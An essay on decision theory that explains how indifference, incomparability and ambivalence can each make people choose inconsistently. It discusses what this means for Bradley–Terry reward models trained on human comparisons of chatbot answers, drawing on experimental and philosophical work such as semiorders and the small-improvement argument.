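# Indifference, incomparability and ambivalence as causes of inconsistent choice

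## Why the same person picks A once and B the next time

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently the second time. Economists call this stochastic choice, though a plainer name is inconsistent choice. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on it since at least the 1950s, many of them with gambles. It also matters to AI developers, because they train chatbots partly on people's reports of which of two answers they prefer. A person may choose inconsistently because they find the options equally good or too close in value to tell apart, because they have no ranking of the two, or because they hold strong values that favour opposite options.

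Suppose a company pays three people to compare chatbot answers. Each sees a single pair, A and B, ten times over several weeks, and picks each answer five times. Their tallies are identical, so nobody could tell from the tallies alone that their reasons differ. The summary rater compares two summaries of a news article that differ by a comma and a synonym. The explanation rater compares a vivid account of how vaccines work with a rigorous one. She can say what is good about each, but she doesn't think either is better, and she doesn't think they are equally good. The grief rater compares two replies to a user whose father has died and who asks whether going to hospital a day sooner would have saved him. Reply A says frankly that it might have. Reply B consoles the user and doesn't answer the question. This rater cares a great deal about both honesty and kindness, and gives priority to honesty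 on some days and kindness on others.

An even split is an idealization, but people do choose inconsistently. In the experiments surveyed in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), almost all subjects pick different gambles from the same set at least once, and most do so often. Agranov and Ortoleva's original study, *Stochastic choice and preferences*, reports that this happens even when subjects get no feedback and so can't learn from trying an option. The psychologist Amos Tversky thought in 1969 that such reversals "reflect inherent variability or momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process" (quoted in Cailloux and Destercke, 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*).

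Repeated judgements of chatbot answers are much scarcer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 17 of 29 (59%) where they had first called an answer "slightly better" and 34 of 46 (74%) where they had called it "much better". The researchers concluded that the slight preferences were too unreliable and built their model on the strong ones only, but with ten people, the gap between the two rates could easily be chance. In the other 12 "much better" cases, the person did not favour the same answer the second time, and a tiny difference in value between the answers is a poor explanation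 for that.

### Strict preference, indifference and incomparability

Logicians and economists define strict preference, indifference and incomparability using a single relation, weak preference. A person weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, if they find A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines strict preference for A over B as A ≽ B without B ≽ A, and indifference as both holding. If neither holds, A and B are incomparable for that person.

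| A at least as good as B? | B at least as good as A? | The person's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for A |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for B |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Incomparability |

Starting from weak preference has the practical advantage that it lets us ask whether the explanation rater differs from the summary rater. If we started from strict preference and defined indifference as its absence, the explanation rater would count as indifferent by definition.

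The summary rater belongs in the third row, or close to it. (He may have a real preference that is too small for him to notice, so near-equal value and exact indifference need separate treatment.) The explanation rater belongs in the fourth. Economists and Bayesian decision theorists commonly exclude that row by assuming the completeness axiom, which requires at least one "yes" for every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives cases that make the axiom look doubtful. A person may be unable to say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, or whether the death of two particular acquaintances would be worse than the death of one particular friend. It would be very odd to say that such a person finds the two equally good. Learning or thinking more settles some of these comparisons, others could be settled either way, and a few may never be settled.

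A person can have definite opinions about every aspect of two options and still not rank them. Cailloux and Destercke give a numerical rule that has this result. The rule scores each option on three criteria. One option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three, unless it trails by two points or more on any criterion. Suppose the vivid explanation gets 1 for imagery, 1 for pace and 0 for rigour, while the rigorous one gets 0, 0 and 2. The rigorous explanation does better on only one criterion, which isn't enough. The vivid one does better on two, but it trails by two points on rigour, which rules it out. Neither is at least as good as the other, although every score is clear. People may or may not follow anything like this rule, but it shows that an unranked pair needn't come from vagueness or haste.

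Ambivalence has no row in the table. A person is ambivalent when he brings to the comparison strong favourable and unfavourable evaluations of the same thing, or strong values that support opposite options. An ambivalent grief rater might strictly prefer the frank reply on Monday and the consoling one on Thursday, have no ranking on either day, or weigh honesty against kindness and find that they balance. We can't tell from his choices alone how torn he is, but psychologists have other measures for that.

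Cailloux and Destercke connect inconsistent choice with incomparability more directly, by building stability into the definition of preference. On their account, a person prefers A to B, or is indifferent between them, only if the attraction to A, or the equal attraction to both, persists over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. Someone whose attraction keeps shifting therefore has incomplete preferences, more or less by definition. They admit that this may not convince anyone who would rather model the person as having a complete ranking and occasionally misreporting it at random.

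Their better evidence is that answers also shift systematically with how a researcher asks. In one study they describe, people considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who simply chose between them, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead supplied a missing figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the full clean-up. Random slips around a fixed ranking would not produce a gap like that. But the two groups were different people, so the study can't show that any one respondent had no ranking.

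The summary rater's preferences can still be complete. He can feel equally attracted to both summaries on all ten occasions. In a forced choice, he must name one summary each time, and his picks vary because his preferences don't favor either one.

### What the Bradley–Terry model does with an even split

AI developers need to turn records like these into something a computer can optimise. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, r, and takes the probability that a judge picks A over B to be

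$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores enters into this. Adding ten points to both leaves the probability where it was. Solving for the difference gives

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The difference is ln 4, or about 1.39, for a rater who picks A four times in five, and ln 1, or zero, for a rater who picks A half the time, as the summary, explanation and grief raters all do.

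These scores reach a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, set out the standard loop. A language model writes candidate answers to a prompt, people say which of two they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The second model is the reward model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and its answer. For each comparison, training tries to make the quantity

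$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

as small as possible. It shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's.

When a rater splits evenly between A and B, half of the comparisons raise A's score relative to B's and the other half lower it. The average loss is about 0.69 when the scores are equal and about 0.81 when they differ by one point in either direction, so training on that pair alone settles at equal scores. The model estimates how often the rater picks A, and equal scores correctly predict an even split.

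Problems arise when someone reads the zero as a statement about value. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) objects that single scores impose a total ordering on preferences, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The scores cannot express the table's bottom row, so the explanation rater's missing ranking appears as equality. The grief rater, by contrast, has strong views. But, as the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes, a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one number, and two large considerations on opposite sides can produce the same zero as two negligible ones.

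A defender of the model could reply that choice frequencies are still useful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) partly agree in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They say that if an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, one can treat that as a weak preference and defend training on it. But they object that random utility models, which explain varying choices by random variation in the value a person puts on each option, do not distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

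In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged the same pairs again agreed with themselves 68% of the time. If we ignore switches to "about the same", at least two explanations fit that rate. Participants could have had a moderate preference in every pair, with an 80% chance of favouring one particular answer each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Or they could have had a fixed preference in 36% of pairs and no effective preference in the other 64%, where they picked at random (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68).

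Ordinary training data records even less. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Each of the three raters would typically answer once, and the answer would be recorded simply as a win for A or for B. They found some repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator rated a stock reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second.

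They took 44 cases from the repeats with gaps of at least 15 points and sorted them by cause. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", answers with no real preference behind them, and 14 to preferences that the annotator had constructed on the spot. This sorting depends heavily on the topic of the exchange. For example, a greeting gives people little reason to prefer anything, so a swing there counts as a non-attitude. That may well be right, but it is a judgement based on the content, with no independent measurement of what the annotator was thinking.

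### What each rater stands to lose

*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) describes an indifferent person as someone who does not care which option they get, or whether someone else or chance decides. So the company can break the summary rater's tie however it likes, such as by picking the shorter summary or the one that another rater slightly prefers, without making him worse off.

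Treating an indifferent person's choice as a real preference can hurt other people. Gerasimou imagines a community choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees; Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each person has to name one option, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground, which then wins two votes to one. This leaves Anna worse off without making anyone better off. If Basel and Cora had been able to name both options, the trees would have won.

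That argument works only because Basel and Cora don't mind which result they get. It fails for people like the grief rater, who may lose something they care about a lot either way. Suppose a chatbot's developers see a score difference of zero between the frank reply and the consoling one, and let a minor consideration such as length decide in favour of consolation every time. The grief rater, who chose frankness five times out of ten, would never get it. He might accept this, or he might want a reply that is both honest and gentle, or want the chatbot to find out first what the user is really asking. The developers can't tell from the zero that they should check, and raising both scores wouldn't help, because the model uses only the difference between them. It is less clear what the explanation rater would lose from a wrong choice, or whether either choice could be called wrong.

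Closeness in value isn't a reliable guide to where inconsistency occurs. Agranov and Ortoleva report that people in their experiment varied their answers almost exclusively on "hard" questions, where neither gamble was clearly better. These were not necessarily the questions where the gambles were closest in value, and differences in expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) predicted little of the variation. The result may not apply to chatbot answers, and a different theory of value might have predicted more. Still, it is evidence against inferring closeness in value directly from inconsistency, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

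The three causes can also occur together in the same person. The grief rater's conflict may be why he has no ranking, and he may find two replies nearly equal overall even though they differ sharply in honesty and kindness. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) describe the three motives in their title as "neither exclusive nor exhaustive". Inattention, learning between occasions, and experimentation (occasionally trying the option one likes less) can each also produce inconsistent choices.

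## Near-equal value: indifference and the smallest noticeable difference

The summary rater may value his two summaries exactly equally, or he may value one slightly more without being able to tell. His choices look the same either way until somebody changes one of the summaries. If he values them exactly equally, any improvement to one, however small, makes it better than the other. If he values one slightly more but can't tell, he may not notice a small improvement either, and he'll keep saying that either summary will do.

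He also has more to lose when he misses a small difference than when two options are exactly tied. The company can break an exact tie either way without making him worse off, but each missed difference may leave him slightly worse off, and these losses add up. Suppose the company trims its summaries by a few words at a time and tests each version only against the one before. Raters might report no difference at any step and still clearly prefer the first version to the last.

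### Luce's cups of coffee

The standard example of this comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). A coffee drinker prefers one cube of sugar in her cup to five. She is given a row of 401 cups, the first with one cube's weight of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the last, so that the final cup holds five cubes. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she prefers the first cup to the last.

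This conflicts with the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, meaning that if A is as good as B, and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C. Transitivity holds for exact equality of value, because equality between numbers is transitive, but it doesn't hold for the drinker's inability to tell cups apart.

Luce's alternative was the semiorder. In its simplest numerical form, each option has a value *u*, and the person has a discrimination threshold *t*, the smallest difference in value that she reliably notices. She strictly prefers A to B when

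$$u(A)-u(B)>t,$$

and she is indifferent when the gap is *t* or less in either direction. Let the threshold be 1 and the values of A, B and C be 10, 9.4 and 8.8. The gap between A and B is 0.6, and so is the gap between B and C, so she is indifferent within each of those pairs. The gap between A and C is 1.2, so she prefers A to C. Strict preference is still transitive, since two gaps that each exceed the threshold add up to a gap that exceeds it too. Her preferences are also complete, because every gap is either above the threshold or not.

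A fixed threshold limits how many clearly ranked options can seem no better and no worse than a given one. Suppose the explanation rater prefers explanation A to B and B to C. If her threshold is fixed at *t*, A and C differ in value by more than 2*t*, so no fourth explanation can be within *t* of both. If she says that a fourth is neither better nor worse than any of the three, a fixed threshold can't explain her answer, and something other than near-equal value must be involved.

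### A sharp threshold or a gradual one

The simplest assumption about forced choices is that Luce's drinker picks at random when she can't taste a difference and always picks the better cup when she can. Her consistency would then jump from chance level to perfect as the difference crosses her threshold.

In the Bradley–Terry model, her choices become more reliable gradually as the score gap grows. She has about a 52% chance of picking the better option when the gap is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. Her chance of making the same choice on two occasions is about 50%, 61% and 91% respectively. With a sharp threshold at 2, she would guess at the first two gaps and always pick the better option at the third. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, points out that Luce proposed two theories of imperfect discrimination in the late 1950s. One was the semiorder, and the other gives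 the Bradley–Terry formula when there are only two options.

Both theories predict that if we improve either option enough, the person will come to choose it consistently. This pattern is characteristic of near-equal value. If the person values A slightly more than B, however, the first improvements to B make the two closer in value, so under Bradley–Terry the person's choices become slightly less consistent before they become more so.

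The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak went further and used choice frequencies to measure value. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, required values to satisfy

$$P(a,b)\ge P(c,d)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(a)-u(b)\ge u(c)-u(d),$$

where *P(a,b)* is the probability that the person picks *a* in a forced choice between *a* and *b*. If someone picks A over B 80% of the time and C over D 60% of the time, A leads B by more than C leads D.

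They saw a problem with this definition. A person will always take six cents over five, and will also always take a large sum over nothing, so the definition makes those two gaps in value equal. They called this "intuitively absurd" and restricted the theory to pairs in which the person sometimes picks each option. The example also shows that consistency depends on how easily a person can see which option is better, which can be obvious even when the difference in value is trivial.

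### Choosing between lines on a screen

We can't observe how much a rater values a summary, so it is hard to check how consistency changes with the gap in value between two summaries. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, avoided this problem by paying people according to the length of the line they chose. The longer line in each pair was always 240 pixels and paid $10. The other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter and paid about 33 cents less for each pixel of difference. The 113 participants knew that one line was always longer, and could look at only one line at a time.

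Each person judged 12 pairs ten times each. On five of those occasions they had to name a line. On the other five they could also express indifference, in which case the computer tossed a coin for them. These are the results for five of the pairs, with 565 choices behind each percentage:

| Difference in length | Named the longer line when forced to choose | Took the coin toss when it was available |
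|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 50% | 19% |
| 5 pixels | 69% | 15% |
| 11 pixels | 85% | 11% |
| 20 pixels | 96% | 6% |
| 30 pixels | 99% | 2% |

The forced choices improve gradually, as they did in earlier line experiments by the same researchers. In those earlier experiments, Gumbel-distributed errors fitted the data better than normally distributed errors. This supports the Bradley–Terry model, since independent Gumbel errors of equal spread produce exactly its formula. But a pooled curve can be smooth even if each person has a sharp threshold, as long as the thresholds differ.

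Duffy and Smith describe indifference in their data as both "thick" and "random". Thick means that it covers a range of gaps, as for Luce's drinker. In standard random utility models, indifference is thin, because two randomly varying values have zero probability of being exactly equal. Of the 113 people in the experiment, 92 took the coin toss at least once. At every gap, some people took it, including a few when the lines differed by 30 pixels and a wrong pick paid nothing.

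They use "random" to mean that people didn't take the toss consistently. In 518 cases, a person took it at least once for a given pair, but in only three of those did the person take it all five times. Even at the one-pixel gap, where forced choices were no better than guessing, only one person took it all five times.

One explanation is that a person's impression of the gap varies randomly from trial to trial, and she takes the coin toss only when the gap seems smaller than some threshold. Another is that an indifferent person doesn't mind whether she or the coin decides, so she might take the toss on Monday and guess on Tuesday without any change in what she perceives. Duffy and Smith accept that people may have randomised on their own in this way. They also note that a person might take the toss because she distrusts her eyesight more than a fair coin. More risk-averse participants did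 take it more often.

So people are inconsistent even in saying "either will do", and even about something as simple as length. If the company gave the summary rater a button for ties, he might well press it on some of the ten occasions and not on others. Duffy and Smith told their participants that one option was always better, and people may use such a button more consistently when they haven't been told this.

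### How many reversals are ties?

If indifferent people choose either option, every reversal might be a sign of indifference. Davidson and Marschak considered this in a 1958 report, published as a book chapter in 1959, as one of several ways to reconcile inconsistent choices with a theory of fixed preferences. Someone who picks A over B and soon afterwards B over A would count as indifferent between them, and someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A would count as indifferent among all three. Davidson and Marschak warned that this "would probably make indifference all-pervasive".

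Suppose the coffee drinker reverses her choice once on each pair of neighbouring cups. If every reversal counts as a tie, and ties are transitive, then all 401 cups are equally good, even though she'd never choose the last over the first. More generally, an analyst who lets a person pick any of several tied options can explain any choices by declaring all the options tied.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested the idea more strictly. They showed 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn a set of 15 menus five times each, without feedback. Each menu had two, three or four lotteries, with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. Participants could also postpone a choice, for a fee of 50 pence or cents if that menu determined their payment.

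Dohmen and Gerasimou treated every lottery that a person ever picked from a menu as tied for best in that menu. They looked for a single ranking, with ties allowed, that would produce exactly those sets of picks. No such ranking exists if, for example, someone sometimes picks A and sometimes B when offered only those two, but always picks A from a larger menu that contains both. The choices from the pair suggest a tie, while the choices from the larger menu suggest that A is better.

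For 80 people (26%), a single ranking fitted all 75 decisions, but for 46 of them the ranking had to include ties. Those 46 would have looked irrational if ties had not been allowed, so indifference can account for quite a lot of apparent inconsistency. Indifference was still limited. Among the people whose choices also fitted expected utility theory, the three most common rankings had only one or two ties among the seven lotteries.

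No ranking, even one with ties, fitted the choices of the other 228 people. For at least one pair of options, A and B, most of them picked A and never B from one menu that offered both, but picked B from another that also did. Indifference alone can't explain this under Dohmen and Gerasimou's rules.

The rules, though, require a person to pick every tied option at least once in five rounds. Someone who tosses a fair coin between two tied lotteries will pick the same one all five times in one menu out of 16 on average, and the test will count that as a strict preference. Some of the 228 may therefore be indifferent people who by chance never picked one of the tied options. The test can also count two options as tied when the person picked one of them by mistake and later corrected the choice. Davidson and Marschak's warning is right about the unrestricted version of the idea, and Dohmen and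 Gerasimou avoid the problem only by assuming that five rounds reveal every tie.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that many reversals did not come from indifference. In the first round, the choices of 106 people (34%) fitted a ranking without ties. By the fifth round this had risen to 177 (57.5%), although nobody had learned anything new about the lotteries, and the average decision time had fallen from 20.7 seconds to 8.1. These changes are easier to explain if people were discovering what they wanted, or getting used to the task, than if they were indifferent.

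At the end of the experiment, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked people about the pairs on which they had chosen differently in the first and fifth rounds. People said which lottery they now preferred, without being told which they had chosen first. They named their later choice in 71% of cases and their earlier choice in 25.5%, and in the rest they said they didn't know. If indifference had caused all these reversals, we'd expect a more even split. But some people may have remembered their latest choice and stuck to it, and they couldn't answer that the two lotteries were equally good.

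Reversals were rarest where one lottery was plainly better. In one pair, both lotteries offered a 50% chance of winning 10, but one added a 35% chance of winning 20 and the other only a 30% chance. Two people switched between the first and fifth rounds on this pair, compared with 93 on the pair with the most awkward probabilities, such as 22.5% and 17.5%. The expected values differed by 1 in the first pair and were equal in the second, which fits the idea that people switch more when options are nearly equal in value. But the other pairs with equal expected values produced between 38 and 86 switches, so the difference in expected value can't fully explain how often people switched.

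Even a perfect fit doesn't show what caused the switching. Of the 80 people whose choices fitted one ranking with or without ties, 65 also passed the experiment's tests of random utility, so a ranking that varies might also explain their choices. Dohmen and Gerasimou tried to separate the two explanations by decision speed. The other 15 people, who fitted only the fixed ranking, decided faster, so the researchers used the median of that group's average times as a cutoff. They classed 40 of the 65 as more likely to have a fixed ranking and 25 as more likely to have a varying one. The cutoff is rough, since it would misclassify about half of the 15 people used to set it.

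People also postponed choices, which indifference does not easily explain. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries can pick either immediately and avoid any risk of a fee. In every round, about 15% of participants postponed at least one choice, while their other choices became more consistent over the rounds. The pair with the awkward probabilities accounted for 192 of the 486 postponements, and 20 people postponed it all five times. They may have wanted to avoid the arithmetic, or they may have had no ranking of the two lotteries.

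## Incomparability and the small-improvement argument

The explanation rater says she has no ranking of her two explanations. A sceptic could reply that she is indifferent, like the summary rater, and merely describes it differently. To answer the sceptic, we need an account of what an unranked pair is and a test that an indifferent person would answer differently from her.

### Why theorists gave up completeness

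John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed the completeness axiom when they developed modern expected utility theory in the 1940s, but they conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither say which of two options she prefers nor say that they are equally desirable. The mathematician Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, went further and called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of the theory. He could accept the other axioms as standards for a rational person, even though people violate them too, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard.

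Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give the example of a patient choosing between a treatment that should give him 20 more years at 70% quality of life and one that should give him 15 more years at 90%. Multiplying gives 14 quality-adjusted years against 13.5, but this assumes he knows how many years he would give up for better ones, which is what he is struggling to decide. If he preferred treatment A to B, B to C and C to A, we could show him that something had gone wrong, but it is much less clear what has gone wrong if he can't rank the treatments.

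Some gaps in a person's ranking are less fundamental than this. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2023) lists several sources of incompleteness, including lack of information, differences too small to perceive, and a basic inability to compare options with many attributes.

Aumann's own theory still gives each option a single number. If a person prefers A to B, A gets the higher number, and if she is indifferent, both get the same number. But A can also have the higher number when she doesn't rank the two at all, so nobody could work out her preferences from the numbers alone.

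### Utility functions that must agree

We can avoid this loss by giving each option several numbers. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, assumed the standard axioms for preferences over lotteries, apart from completeness. They proved that there is then a set *U* of utility functions such that, for lotteries with finitely many prizes,

$$p\succcurlyeq q\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\sum_z p(z)\,u(z)\ \ge\ \sum_z q(z)\,u(z)\quad\text{for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

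Here *p(z)* is the probability that lottery *p* gives prize *z*, so each sum is an expected utility. The person finds *p* at least as good as *q* when every function in the set gives *p* at least as high an expected utility as *q*. She strictly prefers *p* if, in addition, at least one function gives *p* a higher expected utility. If some functions give *p* a higher expected utility and others give *q* a higher one, she does not rank the two. If the set contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility theory and her preferences are complete.

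A committee that acts only by consensus has preferences of this kind, even if every member has a complete ranking. One person can resemble such a committee. Suppose the explanation rater marks explanations out of ten for vividness and for rigour, and gives the vivid explanation, x, (6, 2) and the rigorous one, y, (2, 6). She thinks vividness should count for somewhere between 40% and 60% of the total, but she has no view about where in that range. An editor then adds an apt image to the vivid explanation, making x+ = (6.5, 2), and a useful qualification to the rigorous one, making y+ = (2, 6.5). These are the weighted totals:

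| Weight on vividness | x | x+ | y | y+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.25 | 4.0 | 4.25 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

She prefers x+ to x because it has the higher total at every weight. She doesn't rank x+ against y, because y has the higher total at 40% and the lower one at 60%. The vivid explanation would need a vividness score above 8 to beat y at every weight. A rater who was sure the right weight was 50% would find x and y equally good, so the extra half point would make her prefer x+ to y.

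Karni and Vierø use the size of such gaps to measure how incomplete a person's preferences over gambles are. Suppose someone prefers any sum above $60 to a gamble, and the gamble to any sum below $40, but can't decide for the sums in between. Her range of indecision is $20. She prefers $46 to $45, but can't rank either sum against the gamble.

### The argument step by step

Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, traces the small-improvement argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 imagined a woman apparently indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she were indifferent, she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she doesn't. De Sousa concluded that the alternatives were incomparable for her. The idea of adding a small bonus to one of two apparently equal options goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage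 in 1954.

For the explanation rater, the argument runs as follows:

1. She doesn't prefer x to y, and she doesn't prefer y to x.
2. She prefers x+ to x.
3. She doesn't prefer x+ to y.
4. If she were indifferent between x and y, then, because she prefers x+ to x, she would also prefer x+ to y.
5. So she isn't indifferent between x and y.

The two explanations are therefore incomparable for her. (Philosophers disagree about whether two such options might still be comparable in some further way, such as parity.)

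We can check the first three lines by asking her. The fourth is a principle about how preferences fit together, which decision theorists call PI-transitivity, for preference and indifference. Karni and Vierø build it into their definitions by counting two options as equally good for a person only if, whenever she prefers a third option to one of them, she also prefers it to the other. This definition is equivalent to one that the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok gave in 2006. The explanation rater prefers x+ to x but not to y, so on this definition x and y can't be equally good for her.

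*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows that the argument also works with a small deterioration instead of an improvement. Suppose the editor removes a good image from the vivid explanation, and the rater thinks it slightly worse than before but still doesn't prefer the rigorous one. If the two explanations had been equally good before the change, she should now prefer the rigorous one. This version needs a slightly different principle: if x is as good as y, and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

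People seem to answer as the argument requires. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, contrast the choice between two equally appealing law firms with the choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming an artist. Two extra holidays at one firm should settle the first choice. In hard cases like the second, a significant majority of their participants preferred the improved option to the original but still didn't rank it above the alternative. Messerli and Reuter don't conclude that the options were incomparable, and they think parity or rough equality fits at least some of their cases better.

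### Completeness or transitivity?

Raleigh objects that the argument can be run in reverse. If we assume that the explanation rater's preferences are complete, she must be indifferent between x and y, since she prefers neither. But she prefers x+ to x and doesn't prefer x+ to y, so her preferences violate PI-transitivity. Her answers show only that her preferences can't be both complete and PI-transitive. We need some other reason to say which axiom she violates. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, but doesn't think the small-improvement argument gives us any reason to.

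Philosophers have looked for such a reason in money pumps, which are series of swaps that leave a person worse off by her own standards. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up with what she had at the start but less money. The explanation rater could lose out in a similar way. If she owned x+, she could swap it for y, which she doesn't rank below it, and then swap y for x, ending up with x when she could have kept x+.

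But her preferences permit these swaps without requiring them, and she can protect herself by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. Someone with complete but intransitive preferences, who is indifferent between x+ and y and between y and x, could make the same swaps, so the money pump in this simple form doesn't show which axiom to give up.

Luce's coffee drinker is an example of the reverse argument. Suppose she can taste a difference of half a cube of sugar, but not a quarter of a cube. Let x be cup 200, y be cup 175 and x+ be cup 150, which has the least sugar of the three. She prefers x+ to x, but can't tell either of them from y. Her answers satisfy the first three lines of the argument, even though she is comparing the cups only on sweetness and has a good scale for it.

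This is the threshold objection. The explanation rater might likewise value y slightly more than x without noticing. She would then notice that the new image is better than x, but its advantage over y would be too small for her to notice.

### Improving both options

The coffee drinker's answers change if we improve y as well. Let y+ be cup 125, which has half a cube less sugar than y. It has three quarters of a cube less than x, so she easily tastes the difference and prefers y+ to x.

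Any single scale with a fixed threshold has a similar result. Let *u* be value on that scale and *t* the threshold, and suppose the person notices both improvements:

$$u(x^+)-u(x)>t\qquad\text{and}\qquad u(y^+)-u(y)>t.$$

If we add these inequalities and regroup the terms, we get

$$[u(x^+)-u(y)]+[u(y^+)-u(x)]>2t.$$

Two numbers that add up to more than 2*t* can't both be *t* or less, so she must prefer x+ to y, or y+ to x, or both. If she prefers x+ to x and y+ to y, but doesn't prefer x+ to y or y+ to x, no single scale with a fixed threshold can describe her preferences. The explanation rater's totals give this pattern. At a 40% weight on vividness, x+ scores 0.6 less than y, and at 60%, y+ scores 0.6 less than x.

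The sceptic might suggest that the threshold varies, perhaps because the rater judges rigorous explanations less precisely than vivid ones. The mathematician Peter Fishburn studied such preferences in 1970 under the name "interval orders". Each option occupies an interval on the scale, and a person prefers one option to another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. Equivalently, she prefers *a* to *b* when *u(a)* exceeds *u(b)* by more than a threshold *t(b)*, which can vary with *b*. The proof still works, because the sum in brackets must now exceed *t(x) + t(y)*, but it could be at most *t(x) + t(y)* if she preferred neither x+ to y nor y+ to x.

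This makes the two-sided test stronger than the earlier test, which had three ranked explanations and a fourth that was neither better nor worse than any of them. An interval order can account for the answers in that earlier test if the fourth explanation has a wide enough interval.

The improvements must be large enough that the rater prefers x+ to x, but small enough that x+ doesn't beat y for someone who began with no ranking of x and y. For the explanation rater, x+ beats y once the vividness mark passes 8. A researcher who gets no result with one pair of improvements should try others before concluding that the person has a single scale.

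The test also works with repeated forced choices, where the rater can't say "neither". Under the Bradley–Terry model, score gaps add up in the same way. Suppose she picks x+ over x 95% of the time, and y+ over y 95% of the time. Each gap is ln 19, or about 2.94, so the gap between x+ and y and the gap between y+ and x must add up to about 5.89. She must therefore make at least one of these two choices, x+ over y or y+ over x, at least 95% of the time. If she makes each only 55% of the time, the two gaps add up to about 0.40 instead of 5.89, so no set of scores fits her choices.

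A defender of completeness can still reject the proof's assumption that each option has the same value whatever we compare it with. Raleigh mentions the view, which the philosopher Larry Temkin has developed, that an option's value can depend on the comparison. Someone with this view could say that the explanation rater is truly indifferent in each of the cross-comparisons. So the test counts against near-equal value on a single scale, but it can't exclude every theory on which her preferences are complete.

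### Similar options are easier to compare

A rater will quickly see that x+ is x with a better image. Comparing x+ with y is harder, because she has to weigh the vividness of x+, including its image, against the rigour of y. Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo reported a similar effect for judgements of size in 1969. People were better at telling which of two figures was larger when the figures had similar shapes.

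This creates a difficulty for the test with repeated choices. Suppose a rater does have a complete ranking, with x and y at exactly 0 and x+ and y+ at exactly 0.5, but her judgement is noisier for some pairs than for others. We can add this to the Bradley–Terry formula by dividing each gap in value by a number *s*, which is larger when the pair is harder to compare:

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))/s}}.$$

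Suppose *s* is 0.17 for two versions of the same explanation and 2.5 for a vivid explanation against a rigorous one. Then she picks x+ over x and y+ over y 95% of the time, and x+ over y and y+ over x 55% of the time. These are the same figures that no set of ordinary Bradley–Terry scores could fit, but someone who finds x and y equally good can produce them.

Collecting more choices would be of limited help. Someone who picks between unranked options by tossing a fair coin will choose x+ over y 50% of the time, not 55%. But the rater would have to judge the pair about 400 times for a rate of 55% to be two standard errors above 50%. Even then, a person without a ranking could lean slightly towards one option for reasons unrelated to its value.

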